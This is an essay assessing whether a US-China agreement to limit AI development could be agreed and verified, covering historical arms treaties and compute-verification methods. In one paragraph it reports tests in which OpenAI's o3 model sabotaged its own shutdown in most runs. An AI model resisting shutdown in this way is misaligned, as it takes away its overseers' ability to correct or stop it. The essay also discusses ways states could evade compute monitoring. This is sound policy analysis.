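Even if both governments decided that restraint was in their interest, many specialists doubt that they could turn it into a working agreement. Two American papers from 2026 put the case bluntly. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published by a free-market think tank in May, advises Washington to talk to Beijing but sign nothing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole idea. Combined with academic work on arms control, the objection has five premises:

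1. Permitted and forbidden AI work look alike, so neither country could tell whether the other was complying.
2. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell would learn military and commercial secrets, so neither country would admit them.
3. The United States will not give up its lead, and China will not agree to stay behind.
4. Other states, companies and users of open-weight models could undo whatever the two countries agreed.
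5. Rivals broke or abandoned most of the arms agreements they made in the past.

The problems of recognition and secrecy make each other worse, because the less that is visible from outside, the more intrusive inspections have to be. The historical record, the actors outside the agreement and the rivalry over who leads in AI would matter even if inspection were perfect.

### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

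Nearly every military technology has civilian relatives, and states have still managed to limit many of them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to explain which ones. They classify technologies by two properties:

- *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship has heavy guns and armor, so nobody mistakes it for a freighter. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to wreck it.
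- *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear technology does a few jobs at isolated sites, while aircraft do hundreds of jobs everywhere.

When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a country needs closer monitoring to detect cheating. If the technology is also highly integrated into the inspected country's military and economy, that monitoring reveals more about the country's other activities.

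| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Possible with outside spying or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. In the dead zone, states reached an agreement only on biological weapons, and that ban has no inspections.

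Their best example is space. In the 1960s American intelligence could easily tell what Soviet satellites were for, and in 1967 the superpowers signed a treaty against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Satellites then became more versatile and more common, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't one. The two countries signed major missile agreements in the same period, so hostility alone can't explain the failure.

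Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because the features that make an AI system military are likely to be hidden in its code, and because armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a 2025 paper that compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, also rates AI's military and civilian uses as inseparable. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see.

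This is a strong argument against limits on "military AI". It is weaker against limits on the largest training runs, because an inspector checking such a limit doesn't need to know what the model is for. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) mentions a parallel in a footnote. Between the world wars, the great powers could not tell civilian vehicle production from military production. They could in principle have banned all mechanized vehicles, which would have made violations easy to spot but left their economies without trucks.

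Similarly, a broad limit on AI is easier to check than a narrow one, but it also stops work that nobody objects to. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think controlling the development of superintelligence still could.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places large training clusters between missile silos and biology laboratories. They are big industrial installations that need a lot of power, as silos are, but they may do permitted and forbidden work in the same building, as laboratories may. Daley also warns that compute won't be a permanent guide to danger, because better algorithms weaken any compute limit and models can gain abilities from extra computation while in use, without a new training run. So the reply to this premise is fairly good today but will probably get worse.

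Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what countries do with AI instead of what they possess. A victim can observe an attack even if nobody could have recognized the weapon beforehand. But the response comes after the damage. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a response would be useless after a permanent loss of control.

In a later chapter, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would deliberately make military systems recognizable, for example with special hardware or verifiable watermarks, and companies would join to keep access to government contracts and other valuable markets. This could help with rules about weapons, but it would do little about a civilian laboratory that trains a system it can't control.

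### Letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree not to arm, when arms races are expensive and such agreements could often produce the same balance of power more cheaply. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, since a country could let its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman argue that countries face a transparency–security trade-off, because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected side.

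In their model, one country might secretly arm while the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for future benefits, the watched country will keep its promise if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the watcher detects a program that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the deal saves compared with an arms race or war, *G* is what a successful cheater gains, and *k* is the cost of the program. The left side is the cheater's expected loss when the deal collapses, and the right side is its expected profit.

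For example, let *S* be 5, *G* be 30 and *k* be 0.5. If the secret program has a 10 percent chance of success per period, the watcher needs a 44 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 15 percent, the watcher needs a 76 percent chance of detecting it. Automated AI research could cause such a rise by speeding up a secret project.

The model also sets an upper limit on inspection. The more an inspecting side learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather exploit what it knows than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is both enough to deter cheating and safe to allow. If inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, some deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat and however little the two sides trusted each other.

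There is good historical evidence that states resist arms inspections that could expose their vulnerabilities. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspectors. The sites the inspectors most needed to see included his palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons. In the 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had.

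The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972 without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe think the main change was that by then the Soviet Union kept military missiles in silos and launched its larger space rockets from well-known sites, so the two no longer looked alike. For AI, the first explanation would favor investing in better monitoring, while the second would favor confining large training runs to registered sites.

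Inspecting AI carries a risk that counting missiles doesn't, because an inspector who copies a model's parameters leaves with the model. Even without theft, Daley notes, monitors might learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centers do national security work. Better analysis of the monitoring data would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets, so a country might share less.

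Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them. American data centers fit this description better than Chinese ones, although some American sites also serve military customers. China would probably find the same inspections more threatening than the United States would.

The best reply is that negotiators have already solved this problem once. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty instead allowed limited inspections and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that these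 measures might miss some violations.

Engineers hope to do something similar with computer chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that specially designed hardware could ease the trade-off. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could check compliance without exposing secrets. Another way to ease the trade-off is to have fewer secrets. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post about a plan for joint US–China regulation of frontier AI, favors open research so that people can learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. But with open research, the leading country would give away far more than the other.

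Even with better instruments, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

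### The leader and the follower

Any limit on AI affects the gap between the two countries, and each obvious rule displeases one of them. Suppose the United States is six months ahead:

- A freeze at today's level would make China's disadvantage permanent.
- A common ceiling above today's level would let China catch up, so the United States would lose its lead.
- If both worked at half speed, China would need twelve months to cover the same distance, so the American lead would last twice as long.

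Daley thinks a leading country that expects a lasting, decisive advantage would reject even an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, because warning its rival would reduce that advantage. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that economic and military competition would each push AI forward even if an agreement ended the other.

China has its own reasons to refuse an agreement. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that American export controls left Beijing to choose between indefinite American dominance and self-sufficiency, and that it chose the latter. An agreement that froze the current ranking would offer China the same choice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together, and concedes that this would extend China's exclusion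 from the frontier and could make rivals feel threatened.

Still, unequal countries have signed arms agreements when each got something it wanted, and the two sides don't need the same motive. The 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. In return, Japan avoided a building race against a much richer country. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that governments have used arms control to seek disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once. Its example is the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses.

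A government could also promise something narrower than giving up its lead. The paper on hardware guarantees calls abandoning a large technological advantage a lot to ask, and suggests promises such as not developing technology that would undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent. The leading country could make such a promise and stay ahead, and the other would lose one of its strongest reasons for fear. This seems the most promising answer to the inequality between them, but it addresses only what one country does to the other and would not slow a race toward systems that neither can control.

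### Other countries and open-weight models

A US–China deal might only delay the danger until someone else caught up. Koonin argues in a Hoover Institution paper that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions develop frontier AI, using published knowledge and compute that anyone can buy, so no single government can decide which capabilities exist. Koonin considers rules on the use of AI workable, but thinks people wrongly infer from this that rules on its development would be workable too.

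The essay in China Focus gives a much lower count, estimating that perhaps two dozen organizations in the United States and China hold the compute, chips and models at the frontier. By comparison, it says American trade restrictions tried to influence 50,000 exporters in 2019. The lower and higher counts of AI organizations can both be right, since many institutions contribute to AI research but few can afford the largest training runs. The lower count matters more for a limit on those runs because the two countries have received more than 80 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022.

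The Gulf states, Europe, Japan and others could still build large clusters if the United States and China stopped. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some scholars argue that they colluded to establish the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pressed other countries to join. The United States and China could similarly use access to chips to press other countries to join an AI agreement. Daley notes that any real system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

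Open-weight models are harder to deal with. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang contrasts this spread with nuclear arsenals, which belong to a handful of states and stay in known places.

An agreement can't undo past releases of open models. It could stop the publication of more capable ones if China agreed, but Chinese companies rely heavily on open models to win users abroad. Each new release also gives outsiders a more capable model to start from. Other countries and open models therefore limit how long a two-party slowdown would work, and that time gets shorter the longer the two governments wait.

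### What happened to earlier agreements

The agreements that opponents and supporters cite had very different fates:

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size and total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and newspapers, no inspections | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936 |
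| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five countries | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of civilian nuclear sites | Still in force, though Iraq cheated and North Korea left and built weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All development and stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly built a huge program |
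| SALT I, 1972 | Number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977; the US never ratified its successor and abandoned its limits in 1986 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defenses against long-range missiles | Satellites | The US withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then satellites and other intelligence | The US accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019 |
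| New START, in force from 2011 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections and exchanges of data | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

R Street uses the naval treaty to warn about countries that leave, arguing that by the time Japan began unrestricted construction, the others had organized their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognized. The danger is real, but the treaty is a weaker example of it than R Street suggests, because Japan left openly and the American navy was still below the treaty limits in 1934, when Congress passed a law to build up to them. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with holding down spending on large warships for over a decade.

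R Street's other example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is much stronger. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history, which the countries that complied did not expect. Biotechnology is in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, and nobody was inspecting for violations. The complying countries lost less than R Street implies, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 for America's own reasons. But a ban on dangerous AI research without inspections would invite the same kind of cheating, and a successful cheater would gain more.

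An arms-control agreement can fail even when both sides comply with it. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both superpowers put more warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Developers under a compute cap would have the same incentive to improve their algorithms.

Dodge and Hochberg say that the Soviet Union, and later Russia, complied very poorly with arms-control agreements, while American institutions prevented the United States from cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, adds that the United States typically avoids confronting violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and keeps complying long after its opponent has stopped. The Soviet Union and Russia cheated, and the United States was sometimes slow to respond. But the United States lawfully withdrew from the ABM and INF Treaties, and China could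 reasonably doubt whether it would stay in a new agreement after the next American election.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging case. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Countries could tolerate inspections partly because nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. Dodge and Hochberg draw a less encouraging lesson from the earlier Atoms for Peace program, because some of the peaceful technology and training it spread ended up in weapons programs.

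New START ended because nobody replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a while, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September. The two countries with the most experience of arms control now have no nuclear treaty with each other.

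China has even less experience of accepting limits. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognized nuclear powers, and it signed a ban on nuclear tests in 1996 but never ratified it. No treaty has ever capped the number of its nuclear weapons. In November 2026 it was still resisting Trump's proposal for a three-way treaty with Russia. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) links this to China's smaller arsenal. Trump, Xi and Putin did agree in Shenzhen that month on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for Russian state media, but their statement set no limits.

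Vaynman and Volpe think China seems unwilling to consider nuclear limits until it catches up. If Beijing treats AI the same way, it will refuse a freeze while it is behind. But China is only months behind in AI models, so rough equality could come much sooner than in nuclear weapons.

Most of the agreements that ended had lasted between 5 and 30 years, which is a fairly good record for anyone who wants a few years' delay, though a poor one for anyone who wants a permanent ban. The table makes arms control look more successful than it was, because it omits the many races in which rivals never signed an agreement. Political upheaval ended several of these agreements, but Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest sometimes makes arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

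### Impossible or undesirable

Opponents often argue both that an AI agreement can't work and that the United States shouldn't want one, as Dodge and Hochberg do. They consider verification almost impossible, and put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in authoritarian states at "essentially zero." They also argue that China wants a treaty because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore the treaty. On this argument, a treaty could be signed but would be bad for the United States.

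One way to sort the objections is to ask whether each critic would accept a deal if inspectors could catch every violation. R Street's case depends heavily on the risk of undetected cheating, since both of its historical warnings involve a country that gained by defecting, so good verification would meet much of its concern. Dodge and Hochberg would probably still refuse, because they object to giving up the American lead. They see American and Chinese goals for the world as fundamentally opposed, and want the United States to move as fast as possible while denying China chips, cloud access, software and talent.

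Their alternative, export controls, has some of the same weaknesses as a treaty. To show how hard a treaty would be to enforce, they cite an alleged fraud in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These are failures of the export controls they want to rely on. They believe stricter enforcement could preserve the American advantage for up to ten years, but governments that could track chips that well could use the same records to check compliance with a treaty.

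They also describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. They treat this as a reason to control the spread of AI. Yet their policy of maximum speed addresses only the danger that China will have such systems, not the danger that Americans will lose control of their own.

R Street is more open to diplomacy and supports continuous dialogue, voluntary norms, crisis channels and work toward consensus on military AI. It worries that officials who want something to announce at a summit will end up agreeing to binding limits. It objected especially to the Treasury Department leading the American side, because it thinks finance officials should not set technical norms for AI safety.

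### Which agreements the objection rules out

The five premises have very different effects on the five levels of agreement:

| Premise | Talks and incident channel | Limits on use | Shared tests and standards | Pacing | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden work looks permitted | Little effect | Defeats promises that a country would gain by breaking | Weakens: a developer could hide a model | Weakens; defeats rules about research more than caps on compute | Defeats the ban on research more than the limit on training |
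| Inspection exposes secrets | Little effect | Defeats inspection of military systems | Serious for unreleased models | Serious | Most serious |
| Leader and follower want different rules | Little effect | Little effect | Moderate | Defeats it for now | Defeats it unless both fear catastrophe more than losing |
| Others can carry on | Little effect | Moderate | Serious for open-weight models | Limits how long it works | Defeats a ban by two countries alone |
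| Past agreements ended | Little effect | Little effect | Moderate | Serious only if it must last for decades | Very serious |

None of the objection's premises rules out talks, and even R Street recommends them. Talks are a type of confidence-building measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that these measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The premises also don't rule out promises such as human control of nuclear weapons, because each country has its own reasons to keep such promises.

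The feasibility of pacing is the hardest to judge. Rivalry over who leads in AI is enough to block it today, but that depends on how dangerous each country's leaders believe AI is, and those beliefs can change quickly. Even if leaders changed their minds, the problems of recognition and secrecy would remain. How serious those problems are depends largely on what inspectors could learn from chips and data centers.

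## Whether compliance could be checked

Most plans for checking an AI agreement start with chips, because ideas and code are too easy to hide. Electricity is easy to meter, but steelworks and hospitals use it too. Baker and colleagues therefore think that accounting for AI chips would be less intrusive than accounting for power or ideas.

AI chips also come from a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Most of the finished chips go into large buildings with conspicuous cooling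 equipment.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs, and much of the later work builds on it. Governments would track chips from the factory, the chips would log their activity, and inspectors would re-run samples of the logged training to see whether the results matched. Newer proposals keep these steps and add checks that don't rely on a chip's own log.

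### One check from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without permission. Each country first declares how many AI chips it has, what types they are, where they are and who owns them.

Inspectors then compare the declarations with production and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Inspectors with access to sales contracts and customs records should be able to trace more.

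Next, inspectors visit the declared sites and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips had gone missing, a check of 300 would find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone had removed chips. Guarding exits has a good precedent. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile.

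Finally, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. A data center with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Its operator lists the jobs that used those hours, and inspectors check that the jobs were real, that the rules allowed them and that the hours add up. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. If nearly all the hours went to serving customers, too few remain for a forbidden training run.

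A government that wanted to cheat would attack the weakest of these steps, so the check is only about as strong as that step. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, but they can also look for physical traces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists environmental sampling among the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods, and traces of uranium can expose work that stopped years ago. A finished training run leaves no such traces, so AI inspectors would depend much more on unbroken records.

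### Features built into chips

Some AI chips already have features that could help record how a model was made. *Secure boot* lets only approved basic software start, and a private key lets the chip sign messages. Together these could produce a signed certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. Another feature, *Confidential Computing*, isolates a computation so that an inspector can test a model without seeing its parameters and the developer can't see or alter the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

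The key could also help locate a chip. Servers at known places would send the chip a signal and time its signed reply. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. That would place the chip in a region but not in a particular building.

In principle, built-in features give the clearest view of what a chip has done, but their security record is poor. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. A government that owned the chips would have far more time, money and skill than the student. Many hardware flaws also cannot be repaired after manufacture, so flawed chips might have to be replaced. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120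 billion, and replacing all 20.2 million of the world's frontier AI chips would cost about $600 billion. Built-in features therefore look like a poor basis for a first agreement, though they could support a later one if chip designers started work now.

### Devices attached from outside

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a compromise in which technicians seal the AI chip in a box with a small second processor that signs reports on the chip's work. If anyone tampers with the box, it wipes the signing keys and can destroy the chip. The second processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so both governments could examine its design more thoroughly. Scher and Thiergart think technicians could fit such boxes to existing chips.

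*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a network tap that would copy the data crossing every link between a data center and the outside world. The tap turns each piece of data into a short fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered the data. It sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the original data. The inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where it is checked. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one. A passive splitter in the optical cable lets the operator see everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

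This design aims to make it infeasible to secretly remove the results of hidden training from the building. It doesn't stop the training itself, but keeping the results inside is nearly as good if they are worth little there.

Sensors that measure power draw are the least intrusive devices, and researchers tested several in 2026. About once a second during training, thousands of chips compute hard together and then draw less power while they exchange results. Serving customers produces a much less regular pattern. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 to record 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. The detector distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

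That detector learned from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The result is impressive, but the test used only one chip and a tiny model. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need an automatic way to sort them. The monitor can also fail without warning if the operator has corrupted the recording of permitted work.

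An agreement would more likely start with one meter for a whole building. Using simulated power data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. Against the most effective of the eight disguises they tried, it still detected at least 87 percent of runs over a day. In small experiments, that disguise also made training need roughly two to four times as much compute, so the meter would be useful even if it missed some runs.

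Power readings are much worse at showing *how much* computing took place, because the energy an operation uses varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out more hidden work than the machine could have done openly. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and the agreement restricted how the machine operated, the most an operator could hide fell to about 6 percent of capacity. Six percent of OpenAI's chip stock at the end of 2025 would equal about 100,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under a month.

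### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can test whether a declared job really happened by re-running part of it. For example, a developer might save a model's parameters after every hour of training. Inspectors pick one hour at random, load the parameters saved at its start, and repeat the calculation with the same data. If the result is far from the next saved version, the record is false. The two results won't match exactly, because chips differ slightly in how they do arithmetic, so inspectors have to accept some error. They also need further tests to check that nobody has forged a record to fit within that error.

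The inspectors would also need computers that both sides trust with some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and guard the machines, while the inspected side controls the surrounding building and limits what information can leave it, perhaps to a single yes or no. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement that combines such a facility with network taps and does not require both sides to trust any one digital part.

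Engineers have started to build these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It also describes a testbed of H100 servers at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the methods and publishes its results, including failures. A rack holds at most dozens of chips, so neither project has shown that the methods work at the scale of a frontier data center.

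Scher and Thiergart also discuss a method that doesn't require inspectors to see any code. Operators would divide their chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers, but not the updates that pods would have to exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and networking equipment and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective options if governments need a check soon. The method would make some permitted work harder, such as generating video, and it would become less reliable if developers learned to train with less communication between pods.

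### Employees, inspectors and spies

Building a frontier model takes many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. They propose that employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors, and meet the inspectors regularly in person. An employee could then report a false claim without having to seek anyone out. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes asylum for whistleblowers' families, as well as cash rewards modeled on an American financial regulator's program that has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

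Interviews could catch people who would never volunteer anything, since it is hard for a large group to keep a false story consistent. Interviews and whistleblowing both need little new technology. But a whistleblower in an authoritarian state would take a much bigger risk, so this evidence would probably be a better check on American compliance than on Chinese compliance. It will also get weaker as AI replaces the engineers who might have talked.

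The United States and China would probably have to inspect each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that the parties themselves ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms for checking compliance in past two-party arms agreements. Recruiting inspectors would be difficult because, according to Uppsala University (2026), international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to keep revising their procedures, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do.

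National intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other country's consent, using satellites, intercepted messages and informants. They are the main safeguard against undeclared sites, but it is hard for them to share their evidence without revealing how they got it.

The main methods compare as follows, with most of the times taken from Scher and Thiergart:

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Does it exist? | Time and cost |
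|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and site inspections | Where declared chips are | Size and location of data centers | Yes, with existing tools | Under a year for the registry and counts |
| Features built into chips | What a chip ran and roughly where it is | Signed records or test results | Partly, but a state could probably defeat current versions | 2–4 years for location checks; perhaps 3–5 for secure new designs; over $100 billion if owners must replace millions of chips |
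| Sealed box with a second processor | What a chip ran | Whatever both sides program it to report | Designs | 1–2 years to develop, and another to produce and fit |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches declared work | Fingerprints, plus samples inside a secure facility | Designs and a pilot | A few months for a small team to build a demonstration device |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training, and very roughly how much they do | Power use | Tests on single chips, and simulations | No firm estimate; close monitoring could need millions of sensors |
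| Re-running samples | Whether a declared job happened | Code and parameters, but only inside trusted computers | A pilot | Years of development for use between rivals |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether employees know of a violation | Whatever they disclose | Yes | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Whether hidden sites or projects exist | Whatever an agency can find | Yes | Available now |

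Baker and colleagues group the technical and human methods into six largely independent layers, each of which could in theory verify compliance with a whole agreement. The layers also reinforce each other. For instance, a state that tampers with its chips needs engineers to do it, and those engineers might reveal the tampering.

### How much a hidden cluster could do

Methods for watching known chips don't work on chips that inspectors don't know about. The damage a hidden cluster could do depends on its size. If each H100-class chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips and about eight years on 1,000.

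The larger cluster would draw roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower figure of about 10 megawatts, but either amount requires industrial cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. They cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody hides them, and that detection gets sharply worse below that size. They can't rule out that a government could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried.

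If a country tried to break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP today, a cluster small enough to hide well would take years to finish the training run, and one large enough to finish quickly would be conspicuous. A million chips, about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, could finish the run in three days, but they would draw as much power as a large city and have nearly as much computing power as SpaceX's Colossus 2.

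More efficient algorithms steadily weaken this protection. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year:

| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 11 months |
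| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 3.5 months |

After three years, the smaller cluster could do in about three months what the larger one now does in most of a year. Developers could also reach the dangerous ability without breaking the original limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring many more buildings under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Better chips make the problem worse because the same computing power fits into a smaller building.

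Baker and colleagues conclude that checks probably can't hold back a given AI ability forever. Their more modest aim is to monitor the most advanced systems closely enough that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production and expensive experiments on algorithms. A few years of warning might be enough to prepare for misuse, but the delay would help with loss of control only if researchers used it to make progress on alignment.

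### The hard cases

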